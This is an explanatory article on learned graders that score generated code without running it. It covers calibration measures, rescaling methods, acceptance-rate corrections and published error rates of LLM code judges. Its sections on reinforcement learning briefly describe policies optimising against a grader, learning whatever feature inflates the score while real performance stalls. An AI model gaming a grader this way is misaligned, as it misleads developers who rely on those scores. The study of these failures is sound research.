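# Learned graders of generated code: calibration, errors and optimisation against the grader

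## What is a learned grader of code, and why use one?

A learned grader of code is a machine-learning model that estimates from a program's text, without running it, how well the program would perform. It may estimate whether the program is correct, how fast or accurate it will be, or how likely it is to beat another program. Most recent graders are large language models, some trained further for the task and others only prompted. Researchers check the estimates against ground-truth execution, which means running the program and recording whether it passed its tests, how long it took, or what score it reached.

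### One small program, three graders

Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, use a simple task as their running example: put the letters of each word in a sentence into alphabetical order and leave the words and spaces where they are, so that "hello world" becomes "ehllo dlorw". One of their faulty attempts, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```
def anti_shuffle(s):
    return ' '.join([sorted(w) for w in s.split(' ')])
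```

Python's `sorted` turns a word into a list of letters, and this code never joins them back into a string. The outer `join` accepts only strings, so every call raises a TypeError. Running the code would result in a crash and a failed test.

A *correctness judge* is a learned grader that outputs whether a program meets its specification, as a yes or no or as a score. Tong and Zhang's judge is a prompted language model that first writes an analysis of the code and then condenses it into a verdict. It marks this program incorrect, as the tests do, but its analysis wrongly says that the function returns lists of letters, when it returns nothing. Their other scoring scheme, which weighs each error by its severity, gives this program 0.5, a version with an empty body 0, and two correct versions 1. The tests fail both this program and the empty version, while the graded score also reflects how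 much repair each one needs. The 0.5 is not a probability of passing, since this program will never pass. The next section covers calibration, which determines whether a grader's scores can be read as probabilities.

An *outcome predictor* forecasts a measured result. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write out what the terminal would show after a machine-learning program ran: the type of exception if there is one, then the log, then the score on held-out data. Given `anti_shuffle`, such a predictor ought to produce "TypeError". For programs that work, the interesting outcome is usually a quantity, such as the speed of a GPU kernel, a low-level program that carries out an operation on a graphics processor. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict this speed. They considered it hopeless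 to forecast the time in seconds from source code alone, so they asked for the speedup, the run time of a reference kernel divided by that of the candidate. The model spreads its probability over eight bins, the top one for kernels more than four times as fast as the reference, whereas running the kernel gives a single number, such as 1.71.

A *pairwise selector* takes two programs and gives the probability that one will beat the other when both run. For example, given two correct versions of `anti_shuffle`, one a single line and the other a loop that goes through the sentence character by character, the selector might give a probability of 0.8 that the single line is faster. Running both would instead give two measured times and one winner. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the target as P[Y = k | X], where X is the task and the candidate programs,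 and Y is the candidate that scores highest when all of them run. They also point out that the more likely winner can be the worse choice. If program A always scores 0.6, while program B scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0, then B wins more often, but its average score is about half of A's.

Researchers disagree about what a grader should predict. Lee and colleagues consider predicting the run an unnecessary step, because a model computes that prediction from the task and the code, so it adds no new evidence. If the available evidence gives one of two programs a 70% chance of winning, a selector that picks it will be right on 70% of such pairs, and no selector can do better by simulating the run. They prove this for ideal decision rules, and note that a real model of limited size may still get closer to that limit by reasoning through the run first. Ko and colleagues' design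 also offers a practical reason to predict the run, since an agent repairing a broken program needs the error message, which a probability of winning doesn't include.

The definition has some borderline cases. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), a model choosing between two machine-learning solutions is told that full cross-validation would take too long, and that it may run quick pilot experiments before it picks one. Lee and colleagues would count a pilot as execution, because it gathers new evidence. That seems right, and such a system is better described as a quick measurement followed by a learned judgement.

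### Why not just run the program?

Generated code is often hard to check by running it. *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists the obstacles a programmer meets when asking a model for code inside an editor. Usually nobody has written tests, the program may depend on missing packages or files, and code under development is often incomplete. A generated program might also delete files, so running it safely requires a sandbox. Tong and Zhang add jobs like web scraping, where a tester must first build stand-ins for the outside world. To train their ranker, Inala and colleagues sampled programs from code-writing models, ran them on known tests and used the results as labels. Once trained, the ranker judged programs without running them, so it needed neither tests nor a sandbox.

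With speed, the tests exist and the trouble is the queue. A GPU can time only one kernel at once, because any other work on the chip would spoil the measurement. Khan and colleagues clocked their own evaluator on a single Nvidia A100. To compile, check and time one kernel took 20 seconds on average in Triton, a Python-like language, and 153 seconds in CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level one. That makes roughly 180 Triton kernels an hour, or 24 CUDA kernels. One forecast from their 20-billion-parameter model took 15 seconds, which is hardly a saving over Triton. The gain comes from running many forecasts side by side on the same GPU, which a timing run forbids. (Most of the 153 seconds went on compilation, and compilation doesn't need a GPU to itself. A laboratory could presumably win back some of that time with ordinary processors and no forecaster at all.)

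Programs that train other models are far slower. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites runs of up to nine hours on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle's machine-learning competitions. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), who train agents to do empirical research, observe that a language model can write many programs in one batch that shares the same computation, so generating an extra program takes almost no extra computation. More hardware helps less with execution than one might hope, because each run needs its own sandbox, copy of the data and GPU time, so the resources required grow in proportion to the number of programs.

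Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, put a price on this. They train one language model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. The direct way to grade a proposal is to train a model with the change and see whether its loss falls. For a model of 486 million parameters and 8 billion tokens of text, that takes about 45 hours on one of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. They then suppose a training process of 100 updates, with 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation:

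100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 proposals

25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

At their rate of $14.208 per GPU-hour, the grading alone for one training process would cost about $16.4 million and occupy a cluster of a thousand B200s for 48 days.

The number of proposals is realistic. Lin and colleagues' own main experiment sampled about 24,600, according to the settings they report. But the 45 hours seems high for an average run. They put the cost of 300 real experiments at $60,000, which is $200 or about 14 GPU-hours each. At that rate, the 25,600 proposals would take about 360,000 GPU-hours and cost about $5 million. Executing every proposal would still be impractical at this lower estimate. Lin and colleagues executed 200 and used a language model to grade the rest.

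### What people do with a grade

How much harm a wrong grade does depends on what the grade is used for. It does the least harm in reporting, where grading doesn't change the programs. For example, a researcher can have a judge grade a thousand programs written by a model and publish the share marked correct. Errors distort that figure, but wrong programs that the judge accepts partly offset correct ones that it rejects, and anyone can later run a sample of the programs and correct the figure.

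Grading errors matter more when the grader is used to choose between programs. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N programs and the one with the highest grade is kept. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), small models wrote ten versions of each function and other small models picked one. Picking the highest grade favours good programs, but it also favours programs graded too high by mistake, so the errors no longer offset each other.

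Search repeats this choice many times. AIDE, an agent for machine-learning tasks, keeps a tree of programs and repeatedly improves the best one so far. It normally runs every new program to get its score. Lee and colleagues replaced those runs with their selector, using the new program's probability of beating the current best as its score, and ran only the final submission. After an early mistake in such a tree, the agent spends its later steps refining the wrong program. To reduce this risk, Ko and colleagues use an execution gate, which runs the chosen program whenever the predictor's confidence falls below a threshold.

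Learned graders are used most heavily as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how this training works for code. The model being trained is the *policy*, and each token it writes, a word or a fragment of one, is an action. When the program is complete, the policy gets a *reward*, a number that depends on how the program did. *CodeRL* takes the reward from real tests: +1 if the program passes them all, −0.3 if it fails any, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it does not compile. Training then makes the choices that led to higher rewards more probable.

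Yang and colleagues use a group-based version that is now common. The policy writes several programs for the same task, each program gets a score, and the training procedure subtracts the group's average. Scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 become −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, so the policy becomes more likely to write programs like the third and less likely to write programs like the first. A learned grader can supply the scores in place of execution. If it scores all three programs 0.1 too high, the error cancels when the average is subtracted, but if it scores only the third too high, the policy learns to write more programs with whatever feature raised the score.

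Over thousands of such steps, the policy comes to write different programs from those it began with. The grader is then scoring programs unlike the ones the developers used to train or check it, a problem called *distribution shift*, and its accuracy on the old programs is a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. The reward causes this shift by changing what the model writes next, which selecting among finished programs does not do. Lin and colleagues say they execute some proposals during training because of this danger, since predicted gains can keep rising when real gains do not.

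### From rankers to forecasters

Learned graders of code go back at least to 2022, when Inala and colleagues trained CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code, to predict whether a program would fail and how. They used it to choose among 100 programs written by Codex, OpenAI's early code model, for each problem. On their validation problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, the share that Codex solved with a single submitted program rose from 26% to 39.6%. On the test problems, it rose only from 3.8% to 4.5%. Much of the difference between these gains probably comes from the validation set, which included only problems that Codex had solved at least once in 100 tries. On the test problems, often none of the 100 programs was correct.

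In the same summer, Le and colleagues trained a critic to predict one of four outcomes (compile error, runtime error, failed test, pass) and used its internal signals to give the policy feedback on which tokens had helped. By 2024, Tong and Zhang could skip special training and prompt a general language model to judge code. Crupi and colleagues trace the development of trained graders from Inala's ranker through RankEF, a 2024 model that also learned from execution results, to their own small judges.

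These graders mostly dealt with correctness. The outcome predictors and pairwise selectors of 2026 predict how good a working program will be. In January, Zheng and colleagues assembled 18,438 pairs of machine-learning programs with known results and asked language models to name the better one before either ran. The best model was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Khan and colleagues published their kernel forecasts in May, Yang and colleagues used predicted results as a training reward in August, and papers by Lee, Ko and Lin and their colleagues followed in October. Most of these papers are preprints, and they are less independent than their number suggests. Lee and colleagues trained and tested their selector on Zheng's corpus, and Ko and colleagues drew their tasks from MLE-bench, as Zheng and colleagues had.

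## How is a grader's calibration measured and corrected?

A grader is calibrated if its scores match frequencies: of all the programs it scores at 0.9, nine in ten pass when someone runs them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define this for classifiers in general. For a correctness judge, the definition becomes

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

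where Y is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. No finite sample can confirm this exactly, because few programs share exactly the same score. Researchers therefore sort programs into bins of similar score, run them, and compare each bin's average score with its pass rate.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of programs in each bin:

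ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |pass rate in bin b − average score in bin b|

Suppose a judge scores 100 programs at 0.9, of which 60 pass, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 55 pass. Each bin holds half of the programs, so

ECE = 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.150 + 0.025 = 0.175

The scores are off by 17.5 percentage points on average, and most of that comes from overconfidence in the top bin.

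A low ECE can be misleading. Of these 200 programs 115 pass, which is 57.5%, so a judge that gave every program 0.575 without reading it would have an ECE of zero. The *Brier score* does not have this problem. It is the average squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The judge in the example has a Brier score of 0.290, which is worse than the 0.244 from always predicting 0.575. The *Brier skill score* expresses the difference as a fraction of the fixed prediction's score: (0.244 − 0.290) / 0.244 = −0.19. A positive skill score means the judge beats the fixed prediction, and 1 is perfect.

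Choosing a correction by expected calibration error (ECE) alone can favour less informative scores. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) tested several corrections to the confidence of Qwen3 Coder, a code-writing model, in its own solutions. One correction brought ECE down to 0.014 but reached a skill score of only 0.119, while another left ECE at 0.082 but reached a skill score of 0.402.

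Neither measure isolates discrimination, which is how well a grader ranks better programs above worse ones. For that, researchers use the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random passing program scores higher than a random failing one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(passing program scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scoring has an expected AUC of 0.5. The 115 passing and 85 failing programs make 9,775 pairs. The passing program has the higher score in 2,700 of them and ties in 4,875, so the AUC is 0.526, counting each tie as half. This judge is badly calibrated and also barely distinguishes passing programs from failing ones.

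Poor calibration and poor ranking can occur separately. The judge that scores every program 0.575 has perfect calibration, but its AUC is 0.5, so it is useless for best-of-N selection. A judge that gave 0.4 to every passing program and 0.3 to every failing one would have an AUC of 1, making it ideal for best-of-N selection, but its ECE would be 0.47. An execution gate set at 0.5 would run all 200 programs it scored, and averaging its scores would give an estimated pass rate of 36% instead of 57.5%.

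An outcome predictor needs a different measure, because the result is a quantity and a near miss should cost less than a wild one. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares the whole forecast with the measured value y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the integral over x of (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])², where F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or less, and 1[x ≥ y] is a step function equal to 1 from the measured value y upwards and 0 below it. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to a speedup of 1 and a speedup of 2, and the kernel reaches 1.7. Between 1 and 2, F is 0.5 and so differs from the step by 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. A forecaster certain of 2 would get 0.3, and one certain of 1 would get 0.7. When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute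 error. When the result can only be 0 or 1, it equals the Brier score. The CRPS suits forecasts over ordered bins, such as the eight bins of speedup that Khan and colleagues used.

### SWE-RM: two graders that select equally well

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, wanted one grader for both best-of-N selection and training reward. The programs it grades come from software agents, which take up to 100 steps in a code repository to fix a reported problem. The grader reads the agent's trajectory (the record of its steps) and final patch, then answers YES or NO to whether the problem is solved. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

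Two early versions of a grader, A and B, were about equally good at selecting trajectories but differed greatly as rewards for training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software tasks, picking the highest-scored trajectory raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 percentage points with A and 4.5 with B. The policy trained on A's scores improved smoothly, while the one trained on B's became unstable and then collapsed. Shum and colleagues re-examined the scores and found that A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's and its ECE was about a third of B's.

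This is good evidence that best-of-N results don't predict how well a grader will work as a reward. It is weaker evidence that calibration made the difference, because the graders differed in AUC and training data as well as ECE. Both were trained on 20,000 trajectories, but A's came from several agents and several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from one agent and one collection, with four failures for every success. B may have failed as a reward because its training data covered too narrow a range of behaviour.

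Rewarding a policy with calibrated scores does not always give the same expected update as rewarding it with true outcomes, although Shum and colleagues give a theoretical argument that it does. The judge that always answers 0.575 is calibrated, but a policy that gets the same reward for every attempt learns nothing. Miscalibration can also be harmless, since subtracting the group's average removes any error that all the scores share. A policy needs score differences between attempts at the same task to follow differences in their chance of success, which ECE does not measure.

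For the final grader they collected more than 400,000 trajectories, kept about 100,000 usable ones and labelled each by running the task's tests. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion at a time, for about 20 hours on four machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs. Along the way they varied one ingredient after another. The mix of successes and failures gave the clearest separation of calibration from ranking. They tested each mix on trajectories from two agent models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max:

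| Successes : failures in training | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

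From the first row to the last, ECE more than quadruples while AUC and selection results hardly change, plausibly because the grader learns the success rate of its training data. At 1:8, only 11% of its training trajectories are successes, whereas Max solves 67% of the tasks at the first attempt, so the grader's scores for Max are much too low. This can't be the full explanation, because the 1:2 mix gives worse ECE than 1:4 for both agents.

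More training data made calibration much better. A grader trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Selection improved up to about 25,000 examples and little after that. With fewer than 5,000, selection could get worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single bad trajectory with a mistakenly high score can be chosen over better ones. Training on trajectories from several agents gave the lowest ECE on Flash (0.033, against 0.148 with only Flash's own trajectories), though on Max the agent's own trajectories did slightly better than the mix.

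Some of the improvement in selection came from scoring more trajectories, not from better judgement. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the grader could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and the rest could not be selected. Raising the limit to 256,000 tokens let it score all of them and increased the best-of-32 result from 67.4% to 74.4%.

The finished grader, SWE-RM, raised Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. An earlier grader from SWE-Gym did not improve Flash, which scored 51.2% with it, although the grader's AUC of 0.776 was nearly the same as SWE-RM's 0.783. Its shorter reading limit probably explains part of this difference. The AUC calculation may explain more, because Shum and colleagues pool all 16,000 trajectories. A grader can therefore get a high AUC by recognising easy tasks, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

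SWE-RM was then used as a reward in training. The policy got 1 point for passing the tests, 0 for failing and −0.5 for not finishing, plus SWE-RM's score between 0 and 1. After training with this combined reward, it solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% for a policy rewarded by tests alone. The difference is 15 of 500 tasks, which could be chance, but the combined reward also did better on four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. With SWE-RM's score alone as the reward, the policy improved faster at first but finished weaker than with the combined reward.

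Another grader, which Shum and colleagues label poorly calibrated, did far worse as a reward. The policy trained with it reached 15.0% on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 30.0% when the reward came from tests alone. But that grader was trained on only 5,000 trajectories from a single agent, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of calibration either.

### Rescaling the scores

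A developer could probably remove much of the ECE in the lower rows of that table without retraining the grader. The usual methods fit a function that converts the grader's raw scores into better probabilities, using a few hundred or a few thousand programs that have known results and that the grader was not trained on.

*Temperature scaling* fits a single number, T. The first step is to convert each score p into a logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 into the whole number line. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.6 becomes 0.41 and 0.9 becomes 2.20. The second step is to divide every logit by T and convert back:

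q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The last step is to choose the T that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. For the 200 programs above, this T is about 5.1. It changes scores of 0.9 to 0.606 and scores of 0.6 to 0.520, close to the true pass rates of 0.60 and 0.55, and reduces ECE from 0.175 to 0.018.

Temperature scaling can't move a score of 0.5, so it does little for a grader whose scores are all too low. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a and b, in q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))), and b shifts all the scores up or down. Guo and colleagues call temperature scaling a one-parameter variant of Platt scaling. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) tested Platt scaling on models' confidence in their own code. The raw confidence was generally a poor guide to correctness, and Platt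 scaling generally improved it somewhat.

*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, with values chosen to minimise the squared error against the outcomes. A standard way to find it is to sort the programs by score, start with each program's own outcome, and average neighbours wherever a value is higher than the one after it. For example, five programs might have scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 and outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The second value is higher than the third, so both become 0.5. That is still higher than the fourth value, so all three become 1/3. The result is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1. With only five programs, the values of 0 and 1 at the ends are far too confident. Isotonic regression can fit any rising shape, but it needs more data than temperature scaling to do so reliably.

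Both methods keep the order of the scores, except that isotonic regression can turn different scores into ties, so neither can move a program above one that originally scored higher. In the example of 200 programs, temperature scaling removes nine-tenths of the calibration error but leaves the AUC unchanged at 0.526. If the programs scored at 0.9 had passed less often than those scored at 0.6, isotonic regression would give both groups the same value, which would be calibrated but wouldn't help in choosing between them. *When to Answer and When to Defer* reports the same pattern for code models, where rescaling often makes the probabilities more accurate without improving the ranking by likely correctness.

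Temperature scaling keeps samples in the same order of confidence only when there is a single yes-or-no score. With several classes, a sample's confidence is the probability of its most likely class, and changing the temperature T can change the order. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes, in which image A has the highest confidence at T = 1 and image B has the highest at T = 0.3. A forecaster that spreads its probability over eight bins could do the same, so a gate that runs the programs with the least confident forecasts may pick different programs after rescaling.

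Guo and colleagues also assume that the programs used to fit the correction come from the same distribution as those the grader will later score. Training a policy on the grader's scores breaks that assumption, so some methods refit the correction during training.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Even without any shift, a grader that is calibrated overall can be miscalibrated within each programming language. Suppose half of the programs are in Python, where 90% pass, and half are in Rust, where 50% pass. A grader that gives every program 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its scores are 20 points too low for Python and 20 points too high for Rust. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) makes this point about question answering, where a model could be too confident about academic citations and not confident enough about state capitals. Multicalibration requires calibration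 within each of many overlapping groups, as well as overall.

Campos and colleagues applied the idea to code. Three open-weight models wrote ten solutions to each problem in three collections, which gave 171,420 solutions with test results. Each solution's score was the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, so the study examines models' confidence in their own work, not the confidence of a separate judge. The researchers grouped solutions by programming language, length and complexity. Their most thorough method finds the combination of group and score range with the largest error, rescales only those solutions' scores, and repeats until the Brier score on held-out data stops improving.

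For Qwen3 Coder on McEval, a collection covering 40 languages, calibration error was measured as the average squared gap between score and pass rate in each group. In Rust, the error was 0.556 before correction, a typical gap of about 75 percentage points. Platt scaling, with one curve for all languages, reduced it to 0.250 (50 points), and the group method reduced it to 0.036 (about 19 points). Python's error was much lower to begin with, at 0.064, and fell to 0.051 with Platt scaling and 0.027 with the group method. For complex programs, the error fell from 0.261 to 0.047 with Platt scaling and 0.007 with the group method. In Lua, Platt scaling did very slightly better than the group method. McEval has only about 43 problems per language, so the figures for single languages are rough.

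Because the method treats groups differently, it can change the order of programs from different groups, which temperature scaling can't do, so it improves discrimination as well. With a cut-off at 0.5, the corrected scores separated correct from incorrect solutions on McEval with 76.8% accuracy, compared with 69.9% after Platt scaling. The gain was much larger, from 70.7% to 93.0%, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. That gain may partly reflect the detection of empty solutions, because Campos and colleagues note that GPT-OSS mostly failed by producing no usable code, and a method that uses the length of each solution can spot an empty one without judging the code.

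How much these hidden errors matter depends on how the scores are used. Someone choosing among ten Rust versions of one function loses little if all ten scores are 50 points too high. But the same error would make an execution gate with one threshold for all languages run far too few of the Rust programs, and it would bias a comparison of two models towards the one that writes more Rust.

### From the share accepted to the share correct

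Many correctness judges give only a verdict. The share of programs that such a judge accepts is not the pass rate, but a short calculation connects them. Let t be the true-acceptance rate, the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, and f the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that it accepts. If the true pass rate is θ, the accepted share is

accepted = t × θ + f × (1 − θ)

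and solving for θ gives

θ = (accepted − f) / (t − f)

If a judge accepts 70% of a model's programs, and its false-acceptance rate is 0.30 and its true-acceptance rate is 0.90, the model's estimated pass rate is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.667. This matches a set of 300 programs of which 200 are correct. The judge accepts 180 of the correct programs and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, for a total of 210, or 70%.

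Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with t and f estimated from a labelled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. For code, the labels can come from running the sampled programs.

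The correction can make a comparison between models worse if t and f are estimated on one model's programs and used for another's. Suppose a second model has the same true pass rate of 0.667, but its wrong programs look more convincing, so the judge accepts 45% of them instead of 30%. The accepted share rises to 0.75, and the formula with the old rates gives a corrected pass rate of 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The two models are equally good, but their raw acceptance rates differ by 5 points and their corrected pass rates differ by 8.

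Fiedler (2026) explains why in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The formula divides by t − f, known as Youden's J, so any mismatch in the error rates grows by a factor of 1/J. In his simulations, one model was truly 5 points better than the other. When J was 0.3 for the weaker model and 0.6 for the better one, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth less often.

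Differences of that size occur in practice. Fiedler had two judges mark answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In mathematics, the stronger judge had a J of 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, so using the same error rates for both was reasonable. In biology, the same judge had a J of 0.18 and 0.53, and the other judge 0.09 and 0.38. One of the corrected comparisons in biology was confidently negative when the true difference was positive. These answers were not programs, but a judge of code could plausibly show the same weakness, since models make different kinds of mistakes.

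Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. The PPI++ estimator avoids shared rates. It starts with the pass rate in a labelled sample of the model's own output, then adds the judge's acceptance rate on all the output minus its acceptance rate on that sample. This difference is multiplied by a weight that reduces the estimate's variance. PPI++ stayed reliable throughout the simulations, but it requires labels for every new model, which shared rates were meant to avoid.

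In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this labelling work. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those sets took about 200 hours. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. J is therefore only about 0.2, so small errors in the estimated rates would cause large errors in the corrected result.

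The method fits all the judges and writers together, using 196 observed acceptance rates, one for each pairing of the 14 judges with the 14 writers. The acceptance formula above predicts these rates from 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback for each writer, and t and f for each judge. The fit must also stay close to the known values for writers whose feedback people have labelled. Without those labels, it was off by up to 15.8 percentage points, because lenient judges and good feedback produce the same high acceptance rates. With one labelled set, it matched the best voting scheme, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges vote against it and had a largest error of 2.8 points. With five labelled sets, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points.

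The 1.2-point error is less impressive when compared with a simple guess. Five of the six labelled writers had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback, so guessing each writer's rate from the average of the other five, without any judge, would miss by about 2.3 points on average. But this guess would miss GPT-4, the outlier at 86.5%, by 7 points, and Jain and colleagues report that with four or more labelled sets even their worst result beat the best voting scheme. Their method also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every writer, which failed in Fiedler's biology questions. They call this a strong assumption and acknowledge that a judge's ability to spot bad feedback may depend on which model wrote it.

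## How often do judges misjudge whether code is correct?

Correcting a judge's verdicts requires knowing its false-acceptance rate and its false-rejection rate (the share of correct programs it calls wrong). Published values of each range from almost zero to over 90%, even on code that nobody has altered to mislead the judge.

### Correct programs rejected

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five language models whether short Python functions did what their descriptions required. A little over 700 tasks came from three sources: HumanEval and MBPP, which are collections of small programming exercises, and QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms, each with a known defect. Each task had a correct program and a faulty one. Most of the faults were small bugs deliberately put into a working solution, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. The newest judge was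 Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the other four date from 2024 and early 2025.

Every model judged every program under three prompts. The shortest asked only for yes or no. The second asked for a verdict and then a brief explanation. The longest asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program. These are the results on HumanEval:

| Judge | Wrong accepted: verdict only | + explanation | + explanation and fix | Correct rejected: verdict only | + explanation | + explanation and fix |
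|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Even with the shortest prompt, every judge rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs, while four of the five accepted fewer than one in ten of the wrong ones. On MBPP, Claude rejected 58.5% of the correct programs and accepted 6.6% of the wrong ones. Only on QuixBugs did judges accept a high share of wrong programs, with Mistral accepting 40% and Gemini 22.5%.

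The longest prompt raised false rejection for every model on every collection. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the number of correct programs rejected rose from 184 to 451, while the longest prompt could prevent at most 19 false acceptances because the short prompt had produced only 19.

Jin and Chen conclude that asking for explanations and corrections makes judges over-correct, but their evidence about explanations alone is mixed. Compared with the shortest prompt, the second prompt raised the false rejection rate in eight of the 15 combinations of model and collection, lowered it in six and left one unchanged. Rates also varied considerably when the same prompt was used again. When Jin and Chen reused the longest prompt on HumanEval in a later experiment, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 36.0% to 46.0% for Claude and fell from 34.1% to 25.0% for Gemini. Gemini's later rate is no higher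 than its rate with the shortest prompt, so Gemini's increase in the table may be noise.

Both longer prompts ask for the verdict first, so the explanation that follows can't inform it. These results therefore provide little evidence about judges that analyse the code before deciding, as Tong and Zhang's does. The longest prompt may affect the verdict by leading the model to expect a fault, since two of its three steps apply only if there is one. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help. *CodeJudgeBench*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, compared 26 judges and found that models that think at length before answering did markedly better.

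Judges usually rejected correct programs for supposed errors in behaviour, and rarely for style or speed. Of 4,190 explanations for false rejections, 48% described a supposed logic error, often without an input that would expose it. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% described a supposed boundary error (such as "less than" where "at most" was needed), and 12% were based on a misreading of the task description.

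Explanations were also unreliable when the judge was right to reject the code. GPT-4o identified the correct kind of bug in 58% to 71% of these cases, depending on the collection. In one example, a loop that should count the digits of a number stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The judge correctly predicted that the results would be wrong, but blamed missing logic when the fault was a single wrong value.

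To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen run both the original program and the judge's correction, and overturn the rejection if the original passes and the correction changes nothing or makes it worse. This reduced the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the method uses the benchmark's own tests, and a developer who has such tests has little need for a judge.

### Wrong programs accepted

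Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found the opposite error in some of their results. They took 184 Java tasks and 190 Python tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from open-source projects. Eight models wrote a solution to each task and then judged all the solutions, including their own and the original human-written ones. The models are now old, and the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, dates from 2023.

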